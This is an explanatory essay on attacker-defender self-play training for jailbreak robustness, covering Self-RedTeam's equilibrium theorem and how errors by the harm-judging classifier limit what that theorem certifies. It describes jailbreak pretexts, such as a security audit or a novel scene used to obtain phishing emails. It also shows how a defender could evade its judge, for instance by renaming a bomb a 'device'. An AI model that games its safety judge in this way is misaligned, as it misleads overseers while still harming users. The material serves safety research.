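# What an attacker-defender equilibrium certifies about jailbreak robustness when the judge makes mistakes

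## How does attacker-defender training work, and who decides the winner?

Companies train chat models to refuse some requests, such as a request for working malware. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets around this training. The user rewrites a request that the model would refuse, often making it longer and adding a pretext, until the model complies. For example, someone asking how to break into a guarded building may claim to be auditing its security.

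Safety researchers usually search for prompts that break a finished model, retrain the model to refuse them, and then search again. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, argue that this fits the attacks to a model that is about to change and teaches the model to resist attacks that are already out of date. Their method, Self-RedTeam, trains the two sides together. An *attacker*, a language model that learns to write prompts that make its opponent lose, plays against a *defender*, the model that the developers want to make safe. An automated classifier, the *judge*, labels each exchange, and its labels determine each side's reward without any human scoring during training. For example, the attacker might wrap a request for a phishing email in a story. If the defender writes the email, the judge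 should label the reply harmful and the attacker should be rewarded.

### Policies, payoffs and equilibrium

The method is described in terms from game theory. A *policy* is a player's complete rule for acting. For a language model, it is the probability of each possible text given the prompt. "Refuse everything" is one example. A *payoff* is the number a player receives when a round ends, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training shifts the policy towards text that earned higher payoffs. In a *zero-sum game*, the two players' payoffs always add up to zero, as when two people play rock-paper-scissors for a pound a round. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. In rock-paper-scissors, the players reach it when both choose each move at random a third of the time. If one player favours rock while the other still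 chooses evenly, the second player can gain by favouring paper, so those two policies are not an equilibrium.

Liu and colleagues write their game in the same terms. The attacker's policy π_A produces a prompt y_A, the defender's policy π_D produces a reply y_D, and a reward model r_φ gives the pair a number between −1 and 1. Let V(π_A, π_D) be the average of that number over the rounds that the two policies play. The defender tries to make V as large as possible and the attacker tries to make it as small as possible:

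$$\min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D} \; V(\pi_A, \pi_D)$$

They prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely, meaning that the reward model gives each answer a score of zero or higher. In rock-paper-scissors, the rules settle who wins each round, but no comparable rule settles whether a paragraph about lock-picking is harmful, so the reward model has to decide.

### One round of Self-RedTeam

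A single language model plays both attacker and defender, and its instructions specify which role it has. Using one set of weights for both roles saves memory. Liu and colleagues also hope that a model attacking itself will uncover its own blind spots rather than the habits of an outside adversary.

A round begins with a *seed prompt*, a plain request from a public collection called WildJailbreak. The training set holds 26,000 seeds, half of them harmful and half benign, and the benign ones mimic the form of the harmful ones. For example, one harmful seed is a request for a program that deletes government files, and its benign counterpart is a request for a program that reads public government files. The benign seeds are included because a defender that faced only harmful prompts could win every round by refusing everything, which would make it safe but useless.

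The attacker then rewrites half of the harmful seeds and half of the benign ones, and the rest go to the defender unchanged. The attacker is meant to turn a harmful seed into a stealthier request with the same intent, and a benign seed into one that looks suspicious but is still innocent. In one of the paper's examples, it turns a plain history question about the rise of the Khmer Rouge into a question about a "cryptic prophecy" behind the Cambodian civil war. The defender therefore receives equal numbers of plain harmful, rewritten harmful, plain benign and rewritten benign requests.

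The defender sees the prompt and replies. Before writing its public text, each player writes private reasoning that neither the opponent nor the judge sees. A defender would therefore not be penalized for spelling out a dangerous procedure in its private reasoning, as long as its public answer was harmless. The reasoning still affects how the defender behaves. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B without it, the resulting defender complied with only 52.8% of the benign prompts that were phrased to look harmful, compared with 85.2% when trained with it.

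Now the judge comes in. Self-RedTeam mainly uses WildGuard-7B, a classifier that Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, trained on about 87,000 labelled examples. It answers three yes-or-no questions:

- Is the prompt harmful? (*q* = 1 if the judge says yes, otherwise 0)
- Is the response harmful? (*j* = 1 if yes)
- Is the response a refusal? (*f* = 1 if yes)

The last label, which marks refusals, is needed because not every harmless reply is a refusal. Rao and colleagues give the example of a user asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. A model can explain the command, or it can refuse and say it will not help with violence. Both replies are harmless, so only the refusal label distinguishes the useful answer from the needless refusal.

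Two payoffs follow from the three labels. The first depends on response harm alone:

$$R_{D,\text{harm}} = \begin{cases} +r_{\text{harm}} & \text{if } j = 0 \\ -r_{\text{harm}} & \text{if } j = 1 \end{cases} \qquad\quad R_{A,\text{harm}} = -R_{D,\text{harm}}$$

The other depends on whether the defender refused when it should have. Liu and colleagues list four cases, which reduce to a comparison of two labels. The defender gains if it refuses a prompt that the judge calls harmful or answers one that the judge calls benign, and it loses otherwise:

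$$R_{D,\text{refusal}} = \begin{cases} +r_{\text{refusal}} & \text{if } f = q \\ -r_{\text{refusal}} & \text{if } f \neq q \end{cases} \qquad\quad R_{A,\text{refusal}} = -R_{D,\text{refusal}}$$

The attacker therefore gets a reward for drawing out either a harmful reply or a refusal of a benign prompt. The sizes of these rewards, r_harm and r_refusal, are settings of the method. Setting both to 1 for illustration gives the following sums.

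| Judge's label for the prompt | Judge's labels for the reply | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmless refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, no refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful, no refusal | −2 | +2 |
| Benign | Harmless, no refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Benign | Harmless refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Benign | Harmful, no refusal | 0 | 0 |

In the bottom row, with equal weights, a harmful answer to a prompt that the judge has labelled benign lowers the defender's reward no more than a needless refusal does, because the reward for not refusing cancels the penalty for harm. A larger r_harm would change this. The defender's reward also depends heavily on the prompt's label, which the judge assigns anew to the rewritten text even though the training set already records whether the seed was harmful.

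Some smaller rewards are not zero-sum. Both players earn a bonus for following the required format, and the attacker earns another if its rewritten prompt is classified the same way as the seed. The second bonus keeps the mix of harmful and benign prompts balanced, since without it the attacker could turn every benign seed into a harmful request.

After each batch of rounds, a reinforcement-learning step makes the model more likely to produce text that earned an above-average reward for its role. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Because the same weights receive opposite signals from the two roles, Liu and colleagues scale the attacker's and defender's rewards separately, which they report was critical. Runs stop after 200 steps, which takes roughly two to four hours on four data-centre GPUs.

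Training against an opponent that keeps learning seems to make attacks more varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender ended up using one tactic, embedding the request in a detailed context, for 86.3% of its prompts. Under self-play, the most common tactic made up 29.8%. The defender improved as well. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that a judge or a human scores as having produced a harmful response. For Llama-3.1-8B on WildJailbreak's adversarial harmful prompts, it fell from 67.5% to 21.4%, though here too an automated classifier did the scoring.

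### Other games with a model as judge

Before Self-RedTeam, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Game*, set small language models against each other in dialogues of up to three turns. They trained a "cost model" on a dataset of safety labels to score the defender's output, with values above zero meaning harmful content. They also aimed at a Nash equilibrium, and they measured their distance from it by *exploitability*, which adds up how much each player could gain by switching to its best response while the others stay put. Exploitability is zero at an exact equilibrium, and in their experiment it fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 iterations. This is progress towards equilibrium in a game whose payoffs come from the cost model, so exploitability could be just as low if that model scored some harmful replies as benign.

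Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, use a finer scale. Their system, Safety Self-Play, also has one model in both roles, and an outside language model with written usage rules gives each reply a score *s* from 1 (a refusal or a safe redirection) to 5 (a complete safety failure). The rewards are

$$r^{\text{att}} = \frac{s - 1}{4}, \qquad r^{\text{def}} = \frac{5 - s}{4}.$$

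The two players' rewards add up to 1 instead of 0, but subtracting one half from each makes the game zero-sum without changing either player's incentives. The security-audit pretext at the start of this section comes from a worked example by Wang and colleagues, in which the defender supplied a detailed guide, the judge gave it a 5, and the attacker received the full reward. A score of 3 would have split the reward evenly. Unlike Self-RedTeam, this game starts only from harmful goals and has no separate refusal payoff, so refusing everything would earn the defender the full reward in training. Wang and colleagues check for needless refusals afterwards, on a separate benchmark.

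Some researchers have dropped the zero-sum form. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* describes a non-zero-sum game between attacker and defender in which the reward comes from comparing outputs in pairs. Its authors expect this reward to be harder to exploit than one that scores each output alone.

OpenAI also uses this approach, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026). The company built an internal system, GPT-Red, that attacks its own models in search of prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that a model reads while working. OpenAI trains GPT-Red and a collection of defender models simultaneously, rewarding GPT-Red for causing a valid failure and the defenders for resisting.

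### Judged harm and true harm

In the formulas above, *j* is *judged harm*, which is 1 if the judge calls a prompt-response pair harmful and 0 otherwise. *True harm*, written *h*, is 1 if the pair is harmful by the standard the developers want the judge to apply, and 0 otherwise. A perfect judge would always return j = h. A real judge can err by calling a harmless pair harmful (j = 1, h = 0) or a harmful pair harmless (j = 0, h = 1).

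| | Judge passes the reply (j = 0) | Judge calls it harmful (j = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Reply is harmful (h = 1)** | Miss (false negative) | Correct detection |
| **Reply is harmless (h = 0)** | Correct pass | False alarm (false positive) |

If the defender writes a workable phishing email below a paragraph of warnings, and the judge mistakes the warnings for a refusal and passes the reply, that is a *miss*. If the defender explains how to kill a Python process and the judge flags the reply because of the word "kill", that is a *false alarm*. Rao and colleagues found errors like the first example in an early version of their classifier for telling refusals from answers. Most of the troublesome categories were answers with caveats and warnings attached, so they generated extra training data to cover them.

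The standard behind *h* is less precise than the notation implies. For WildGuard's test set, three annotators labelled each of 1,725 prompt-response pairs, and a majority vote decided the final label. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.50 on whether a response was harmful and 0.72 on whether it was a refusal, which is easier to judge. So when a judge disagrees with the annotators, sometimes the judge is wrong and sometimes the case is hard. The phishing email is a clear case, so a judge that passes it has made a mistake.

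Errors like these matter because the judge's verdicts determine the players' rewards. When the judge misses a harmful reply, the defender receives +r_harm and the attacker is penalized, even though the attack succeeded. When the judge flags a harmless reply as harmful, the defender is penalized and the attacker is rewarded. The training step uses these rewards exactly as it would use correct ones, because *h* does not appear in the formulas and neither player observes it.

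The equilibrium theorem has the same limit, because in it a safe reply means one that the reward model scores as safe. The defender's users and the people its answers could hurt care about true harm, *h*, so the question is how much an equilibrium in judged harm can guarantee about *h*.

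## What exactly does the equilibrium theorem guarantee?

Liu and colleagues state their safety guarantee as Theorem 1 and prove it in Appendix B for a simplified version of the game. In this version the reward model's score, *r*, is −1 for an unsafe reply and zero or higher for a safe one. Write π_A* and π_D* for the two policies at a Nash equilibrium, and π_D*(y_A) for the defender's reply to the prompt y_A. Then

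$$r\big(y_A, \pi_D^*(y_A)\big) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } y_A.$$

"Every prompt" includes prompts that the attacker never sends. A benchmark can only test the prompts on its list, so a proof that covered every possible prompt would be very valuable.

### The proof

The argument is by contradiction. Suppose the two policies are at equilibrium, but the defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt y⁰. For example, y⁰ might ask for a phishing email as part of a scene in a novel. The defender writes the email, and the judge scores it −1.

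The attacker could then switch to sending y⁰ in every round, which would bring the average score down to −1. At an equilibrium the attacker cannot gain by switching, so its present policy must already do at least as well:

$$V(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*) \le -1.$$

The defender could also switch, to a policy π_D⁰ that refuses every prompt. A refusal is always safe, so it never scores below zero:

$$V(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^0) \ge 0.$$

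Switching to constant refusal would therefore raise the defender's average by at least 1. But at an equilibrium the defender cannot gain by switching either, so the prompt y⁰ cannot exist.

Nobody has to find y⁰ or train a model that refuses everything. The proof needs only that each player could have made the switch.

### What the proof takes for granted

The argument rests on four premises, and the last two are about the players rather than the scoring:

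- Unsafe replies score −1, and safe replies score zero or more.
- The defender can always refuse, and a refusal never scores below zero.
- The attacker can send any prompt, as often as it likes.
- Both players have reached an equilibrium.

In the proof, "unsafe" only means a score of −1. Nothing in the proof depends on what a reply could do in the world, so it would also hold for a much worse judge. Suppose the judge gives −1 to any reply containing the word "bomb" and 0 to everything else. A refusal that avoids the word scores 0, so both steps of the proof still hold, and at equilibrium the defender never writes "bomb". It could still explain how to build one by calling it a device. WildGuard is a far better judge than this word filter, but the proof doesn't depend on the difference.

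The rewards used in training fit the scoring premises only if r_harm, the reward for harmlessness, is larger than r_refusal, the reward for refusing at the right times. If the two are equal, a harmful answer to a prompt labelled benign earns 0 in total, so it would count as safe under the theorem even though the judge labelled it harmful. If r_harm is larger, the total is negative exactly when the judge labels the answer harmful. A needless refusal still earns a little more than zero, and the proof carries over, provided that the judge never flags a refusal as harmful.

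The attacker is also less free in training than in the proof, because it earns a bonus for keeping the seed prompt's classification. If the seed is a history question, an attacker that sends the phishing request loses the bonus. If the bonus were a strict rule, the attacker could no longer send y⁰ every time.

A weaker version of the theorem still holds for every prompt that the rules let the attacker send from at least one seed. To see why, suppose the rules allow y⁰ for one seed. Whenever that seed comes up, the attacker will send y⁰ or another prompt that scores −1. The defender could then gain by refusing those prompts and leaving its other replies unchanged, which contradicts the equilibrium. People who use the finished model do not start from seeds, so the guarantee may not cover their prompts.

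Attackers can also spread an attack over several messages, whereas a round of the game has one prompt and one reply. Liu and colleagues tested this with X-Teaming, a method that plans attacks across a conversation. With GPT-4o as the judge, it succeeded against 88% of its targets on the original Qwen2.5-7B and 80% after self-play training, so training on single prompts helped this model only a little.

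### From judged harm to true harm

Suppose the defender answers one prompt, *x*, many times. Four shares describe the results, each taken over all of its replies to *x*:

- *H*(*x*) is the share that is truly harmful (h = 1).
- *J*(*x*) is the share that the judge calls harmful (j = 1).
- *M*(*x*) is the share that is harmful but passes the judge (misses).
- *F*(*x*) is the share that is harmless but flagged (false alarms).

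The truly harmful replies consist of correct detections and misses. The flagged replies consist of correct detections and false alarms. Subtracting one from the other removes the correct detections and leaves

$$H(x) = J(x) + M(x) - F(x).$$

For example, suppose the judge flags 30 of 1,000 replies to the same prompt, of which 25 are harmful and 5 are harmless. It passes the other 970, of which 12 are harmful. As shares of all 1,000 replies, the judged harm rate is 3.0%, the miss rate is 1.2% and the false alarm rate is 0.5%. The true harm rate is 3.0 + 1.2 − 0.5 = 3.7%, which matches the count of 37 harmful replies.

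This miss rate differs from the false-negative rate that developers usually report for a classifier, which divides the misses by the harmful replies alone. In the example, that would be 12 out of 37, or 32%. *M*(*x*) also depends on what this defender writes. We can't take it from a judge's error rate on a test set of other models' replies, since the defender may write kinds of text that the test set lacks.

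Now apply the theorem. If the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt, then at equilibrium the judge flags nothing, so *J*(*x*) = 0. A false alarm is a flagged reply, so *F*(*x*) = 0 as well. What remains is

$$H(x) = M(x).$$

**The true harm rate at equilibrium equals the miss rate**, which the theorem does not limit. If the judge always passes the earlier phishing email, written below a paragraph of warnings, the judged harm rate for that prompt is 0% and the true harm rate is 100%, but both players can still be at equilibrium.

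A similar bound holds when judged harm is low but not zero. If *J*(*x*) is at most *v* on every prompt, then dropping the false alarms, which can only lower the total, gives

$$H(x) \le v + M(x) \le v + \max_{x'} M(x').$$

With *v* at 2% and a miss rate of 5% on the worst prompt, true harm is at most 7% on any prompt. The bound is useful only if both numbers are small, and training against the judge directly targets only *v*. Suppose the defender in the example above changed the 25 detected harmful replies just enough for the judge to pass them. Judged harm would fall by 2.5 percentage points, misses would rise by the same amount, and true harm would stay at 3.7%.

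The same identity holds for averages over a set of prompts. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's measured attack success rate after training is 21.4%. Its true rate is 21.4% plus the judge's misses minus its false alarms, so it could be higher or lower.

### How the authors describe the guarantee

Liu and colleagues state the main limit, which is that a safe reply is safe "as judged by the reward model". In Appendix B.1, they add that convergence to an equilibrium is not guaranteed, and they treat the shaping terms (extra rewards that steer training) as constraints on the players rather than as part of the zero-sum payoff. With those qualifications, and with one fixed reply per prompt, the theorem is a correct result about scores.

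Shorter accounts tend to omit the qualifications. According to the paper's abstract, a defender at equilibrium "produces safe responses against any adversarial input", with no mention of who decides what is safe. Jaques (2025), one of the paper's authors, frames the result more strongly in her talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*. She first complains that over a billion people a week use language models that come with no guarantee against, for instance, explaining how to build a bomb. She then presents the game as a route to such a guarantee, since at equilibrium the defender can respond safely to any prompt.

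Jaques makes the guarantee conditional on the game converging, and describes the work as "at least pointing us in the right direction to a provably safe model". She also tells the audience that a reward model scores the game, but she does not limit the guarantee to that model's verdicts. The convergence condition does not add that limit, because the reward model can still miss harmful responses after the game has converged. Working bomb instructions are dangerous whether or not a classifier flags them, so the theorem does not provide the guarantee that her opening asks for.

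The talk's other headline figure, a reduction in harmful outputs of up to 95%, is a measurement and does not come from the proof. Liu and colleagues report that, for Llama-3.1-8B, harmful replies to the plain harmful prompts in WildGuard's test set fell from 6.3% to 0.3%, a drop of about 95%. On WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, the drop was 68%.

### Safe on average, or safe every time?

A chat model usually samples its replies, so it can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. The printed proof uses π_D(y_A) as though each prompt had a single reply. For a defender that randomises, the same argument shows only that the *average* score on each prompt is at least zero. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism, and a small example shows that it matters.

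Suppose there are only two prompts. One asks for malware, and the defender's best response is to refuse, which scores 0. The other asks how to remove a stain, and a helpful answer scores +1. The attacker always asks for malware, and the defender always refuses. If asked about the stain, the defender would give the helpful answer half the time and otherwise recommend a mixture of cleaning products that gives off poisonous gas, which the judge scores −1.

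This is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing its policy alone. If the attacker switched to the stain question, the average score would still be 0. If the defender corrected its stain answers, its payoff would not change, because the attacker never asks about stains. The judge would still flag half of the defender's answers to an innocent question.

One half is the worst case under this scoring. Let *p* be the share of replies to a prompt that the judge calls unsafe, and let *s* be the highest score that any safe reply to it can earn. The average can be zero or more only if

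$$-p + (1-p)s \ge 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \le \frac{s}{1+s}.$$

The limit is 50% when *s* = 1 and 20% when *s* = 0.25. If no reply can score above zero, as with the malware request, the limit is 0. This limit replaces *v* in the earlier bound on true harm, so a defender that randomises at equilibrium may produce a good deal of judged harm on top of the misses.

Wen and colleagues close this gap by requiring a stricter equilibrium. In a *subgame perfect* equilibrium, the defender's policy must be the best possible response to each prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. The stain example fails this test because the defender could do better on the stain question by always giving the helpful answer.

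The proof fixes one prompt and describes the defender's best policy for it. The defender can give the highest-scoring reply every time, so its best average score equals that highest score. Giving a lower-scoring reply, even rarely, would lower the average. Every reply that the best policy might give must therefore earn the highest score available, which is at least zero because the defender can refuse.

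The result guarantees that every reply scores zero or higher, which is how Wen and colleagues define safety. They are right to call this stronger than the original theorem, but only as a claim about scores. In their experiments, the score comes from Qwen3Guard, another automated classifier, which labels replies as safe, unsafe or controversial. They count "controversial" as harmful, which should reduce misses but increase false alarms. The identity still applies, so true harm equals the miss rate once every reply passes the judge.

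### From always refusing to an ideal defender

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that a defender can meet the theorem's safety guarantee by refusing everything, in which case the guarantee would be of little use. This result keeps the assumptions of the simplified game and sets the score for a refusal at exactly zero on every prompt.

A defender that always refuses has an average score of zero whatever the attacker does, so the attacker has no reason to change. If the attacker sends only prompts on which no reply can score above zero, such as requests for malware, the defender has no reason to change either, because answering would gain it nothing and might score −1. The pair is therefore an equilibrium. The defender would also refuse to help with a stain, but the attacker never asks about one, so the defender gives up no points by refusing.

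La Malfa and colleagues assume that the attacker stays close to a reference policy that concentrates on such prompts, as it might if training started from a model built for attacks and allowed only small changes. They measure closeness by *total variation distance*, the share of probability that must be moved to turn one policy into the other. Scores lie between −1 and 1, so moving 1% of the attacker's probability to other prompts changes the average score by at most 0.02. The defender can therefore gain only a little from answering a nearby attacker. Even a small gain would break the equilibrium, so La Malfa and colleagues restrict the claim to nearby attackers that leave the defender no gain.

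The defender at the other extreme, called an oracle, gives the highest-scoring reply to every prompt. It refuses the malware request and answers the stain question as helpfully as possible. The attacker again does best against it by sending only malicious prompts, which hold the average score at zero.

There are many equilibria in between, such as one where the defender refuses requests for malware, answers questions about stains and refuses questions about history. All of them have the same average score, because each player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium of a zero-sum game. The equilibrium payoff therefore does not show whether the defender is useful.

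This criticism of the theorem is fair, but it applies less to the training method. Self-RedTeam rewards the defender more for answering a benign prompt than for refusing it, rather than scoring every refusal at zero. If the defender always refused, the attacker would have a reason to send benign prompts, and the defender could then get a higher reward by answering them. Constant refusal is therefore not an equilibrium under these rewards, at least while the judge labels the prompts correctly.

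The trained models also still answer most harmless questions rather than refusing everything. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B answered 94.8% before self-play training and 96.0% after it. In their own comparison, La Malfa and colleagues found a fall from 91.2% to 88.8%.

Subgame perfection also rules out the defender that always refuses, because refusing the stain question is not the best response to it. In the game that La Malfa and colleagues analyse, only the oracle meets this stricter condition. But the oracle is ideal only by the judge's scores, so if a harmful reply to some prompt gets the top score, the oracle may give that reply every time.

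### Does training reach an equilibrium?

At an exact equilibrium of the simplified game with fixed replies, the judge would flag no replies. The trained models fall well short of that. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B gave replies scored as harmful to 48.9% of WildJailbreak's adversarial harmful prompts after training, down from 86.4% before. Wen and colleagues say that computing an exact subgame perfect equilibrium is generally intractable for large language models. Instead, they train the two models in turn, holding one fixed while the other improves.

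A near-equilibrium would still be worth something. Let δ be the exploitability, the total that the players could gain by each switching to its best response. In the simplified game, the defender's best response to the attacker earns at least zero, because it could refuse. The attacker's best response to the defender brings the average score down at least as far as sending the defender's worst prompt every time. Exploitability is the difference between those two averages, so the average score on the worst prompt cannot be lower than −δ. The limit on judged harm becomes

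$$J(x) \le \frac{s + \delta}{1 + s}.$$

On a prompt where no reply can score above zero, an exploitability δ of 0.05 would mean that the judge flags at most 5% of the replies. But δ is hard to measure because it requires the best possible attacker, and a researcher can only train a strong one and record how well it does. If a better attacker exists, the true δ is higher than the measured value, so a low measurement does not prove that the worst prompt is safe.

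In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing *only its own* policy, but in Self-RedTeam one model plays both attacker and defender, so the two share their weights. La Malfa and colleagues point out that a training step meant to improve the defender also changes the attacker, and may weaken it. Training could then stabilize because the attacker has stopped finding new attacks, even though a separate attacker would still find some.

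To test this, La Malfa and colleagues built Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, which freezes the shared model and gives each role its own small set of extra weights, so that training one role doesn't change the other's weights. They then had attackers from both methods try to break the original, untrained defender on 100 harmful requests. With the 3B model, the attacker with separate weights succeeded on 35% of the requests and the Self-RedTeam attacker on 18%. With the 7B model, the figures were 24% and 9%. GPT-5.4, which judged whether each attack succeeded, attributed part of the 3B gap to the Self-RedTeam attacker often writing instructions for improving a prompt instead of a prompt. La Malfa and colleagues also noticed similar leftover instructions in some of the 3B attacks from separate weights.

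They also set each method's attacker against the other method's defender. The attackers with separate weights broke the Self-RedTeam defenders on 17% of requests at 3B and 18% at 7B, while the Self-RedTeam attackers broke the defenders with separate weights on 6% at both sizes. With 100 requests per comparison, each figure could easily be off by several points, but the attackers with separate weights did better at both sizes.

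The 17% and 18% don't prove that Self-RedTeam had not reached an equilibrium, because GPT-5.4 judged these attacks, while WildGuard set the rewards in training. If WildGuard would also have flagged the replies, the defender was still losing rounds under the judge it trained with, and training had stopped before equilibrium. If WildGuard would have passed them, they are WildGuard's misses (assuming that GPT-5.4 was right), and the defender could have given the same replies at a perfect equilibrium. Scoring the same replies with WildGuard would show how many belong to each group.

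## Which judge errors break the guarantee, and which only blur it?

Two judges can make the same number of mistakes and still have very different effects on the defender. The chance of a *random error* can depend on whether the text is harmful, but not on anything else about it. *Systematic error* recurs on particular texts, so a player can learn to produce those texts. Random error does little damage to the equilibrium guarantee.

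### Random error in a game about harm

Suppose the judge flags a harmless reply with probability *a* and passes a harmful one with probability *b*, drawing afresh each time. Unlike *F*(*x*) and *M*(*x*), these rates are taken over the harmless and the harmful replies separately. The average verdict is *a* for a harmless reply and 1 − *b* for a harmful one. One formula covers both:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,j \mid h\,] = a + (1 - a - b)\,h.$$

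With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, the judge flags 10% of harmless replies and 80% of harmful ones. A harmful reply's chance of being flagged is therefore 0.7 higher than a harmless reply's, compared with a difference of 1 under a perfect judge.

In a game scored only on harm, the defender loses one point and the attacker gains one for each flag. Whatever the players do, random error lowers the defender's average payoff by *a* and multiplies the loss from harm by 1 − *a* − *b*. If *a* + *b* is below 1, this multiplier is positive, so neither change affects which of two policies scores higher, and the judged game has exactly the same equilibria as the true game.

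The guarantee then holds for true harm. The theorem's proof applies to the true game, so the defender does no harm on any prompt at equilibrium. The game scored by the noisy judge has the same equilibria, but the judge would still flag 10% of the replies, all of them false alarms. Counting those flags would make the defender look less safe than it is.

If *a* + *b* equals 1, the verdicts carry no information and every pair of policies is an equilibrium. If the sum is above 1, both players' incentives reverse. For example, a judge with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.7 flags 60% of harmless replies but only 30% of harmful ones, so the defender scores higher by giving harmful replies.

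Much of the research on this formula concerns *verifiers*, the programs or models that check whether an answer to a maths or coding problem is correct. A verifier sets the reward in training, as the judge does here, but there is usually no attacker. The error names are also reversed, because a verifier's "false positive" is a wrong answer it accepts, which corresponds to a miss by the judge.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random error affects the course of training. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives a bad answer, η the learning rate and σ(*p*) the standard deviation of the rewards. In their simplified model of training,

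$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{1-a-b}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Every factor on the right except 1 − *a* − *b* is positive whenever the model gives both good and bad answers. The sign of 1 − *a* − *b* therefore determines whether the share of bad answers falls toward zero or rises toward one, and its size affects only how fast that happens. When Rad and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards, its accuracy rose when 1 − *a* − *b* was positive and fell when it was negative.

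*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, reports other results that fit the formula. In one, training with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a maths benchmark from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. With rewards reversed on 50% of the questions, the model did not learn, as the formula predicts.

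The formula does not fit every result. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where the formula predicts only slower learning. In the Python experiments, accepting bad answers also did more damage than rejecting good ones. With *a* + *b* at 0.7, the model scored 14.6 when most errors accepted bad answers and 16.0 when most rejected good ones, compared with 20.8 with a clean reward. If the same holds for harmfulness judges, missing a harmful response does more damage than raising a false alarm.

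### Adding a reward for usefulness

Because developers also want the defender to be useful, random judge errors can change which reply is best. Suppose a harmful answer is worth 0.8 to the user who asked for it, a refusal is worth 0, and the penalty for harm is 1. With a perfect judge, the harmful answer scores 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 and the refusal scores 0, so the defender refuses.

The noisy judge flags the harmful answer 80% of the time and the refusal 10% of the time:

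| | Perfect judge | Judge with *a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | −0.1 |

The harmful answer now wins because random error has cut the effective penalty for harm from 1 to 0.7 without changing the reward for usefulness. The same is true of any harmful answer worth between 0.7 and 1, which would have lost without the error.

Self-RedTeam has a similar trade-off when the judge labels a disguised harmful request benign. With a perfect judge of replies, refusing earns the higher reward as long as r_harm is larger than r_refusal. With the noisy judge, r_harm must be larger than r_refusal/0.7, or about 1.43 times r_refusal, for that to hold.

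The penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point also competes with the harm penalty. Let λ be the harm penalty and β the weight on staying close. If the defender has no other payoffs, its best policy multiplies the starting odds of a harmful reply by

$$e^{-\lambda(1-a-b)/\beta}.$$

If the starting model gives harmful replies half the time and training with a perfect judge would bring this down to 1%, the same training with the noisy judge would stop at about 4%. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also notes that random error can have the same effect as changing the balance between the reward and this penalty.

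If the developers know *a* and *b*, they can undo the change. Cai and colleagues replace each verdict with a corrected one, which in the notation used here is

$$\hat{h} = \frac{j - a}{1 - a - b}.$$

A flag then counts as 1.29 and a pass as −0.14. On average, a harmful reply gets 0.8 × 1.29 + 0.2 × (−0.14) = 1 and a harmless reply gets 0, the same scores a perfect judge would give. In the usefulness example, the defender goes back to refusing.

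The correction becomes unstable as *a* + *b* approaches 1, because it then divides by a number close to zero. It also requires the judge to be equally likely to miss any harmful reply.

### A bound for any pattern of error

A result from game theory applies whatever the pattern of the judge's errors. If the judged payoffs differ from the true ones by at most *e*, for both players and for every possible pair of prompt and reply, then every equilibrium of the judged game is a *2e-equilibrium* of the true game. This means that neither player could gain more than 2*e* in true payoff by changing its own policy.

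The proof is short. Write *u* for one player's true payoff and û for its judged payoff. Let *s* be the pair of policies at the judged equilibrium, and *s′* the pair after this player switches. Then

$$u(s') - u(s) \;\le\; \big[\hat u(s') + e\big] - \big[\hat u(s) - e\big] \;=\; \hat u(s') - \hat u(s) + 2e \;\le\; 2e.$$

The first step allows for the largest possible error at both *s* and *s′*. The last step holds because no player at an equilibrium can raise their judged payoff by switching. The same steps hold for policies that randomise, since an average of errors that are each at most *e* is also at most *e*.

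In the usefulness example, the average penalties are off by 0.1 for a refusal and 0.2 for a harmful answer, so *e* is 0.2 and the bound is 0.4. Giving the harmful answer lowers the defender's true payoff by 0.2. In the game about harm alone, the bound is also 0.4, but the loss is zero. The bound has to cover the worst arrangement of errors, so it can be far higher than the actual loss when errors are random.

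The result comes from *empirical game theory*, which studies games whose payoffs have to be estimated from samples of play. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues proved it in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) and applied it to versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. They had between 63 and 133 games for each pairing of three versions. From these they calculated, with at least 78% confidence, that every estimated win rate was within 0.15 of the true one, so the equilibrium of the estimated game was a 0.3-equilibrium of the real one.

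The bound also works in the other direction. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) shows that every equilibrium of the true game is a 2*e*-equilibrium of the estimated one. Searching the estimated game's 2*e*-equilibria will therefore find all the true equilibria, along with some false ones that are at worst 4*e*-equilibria of the true game.

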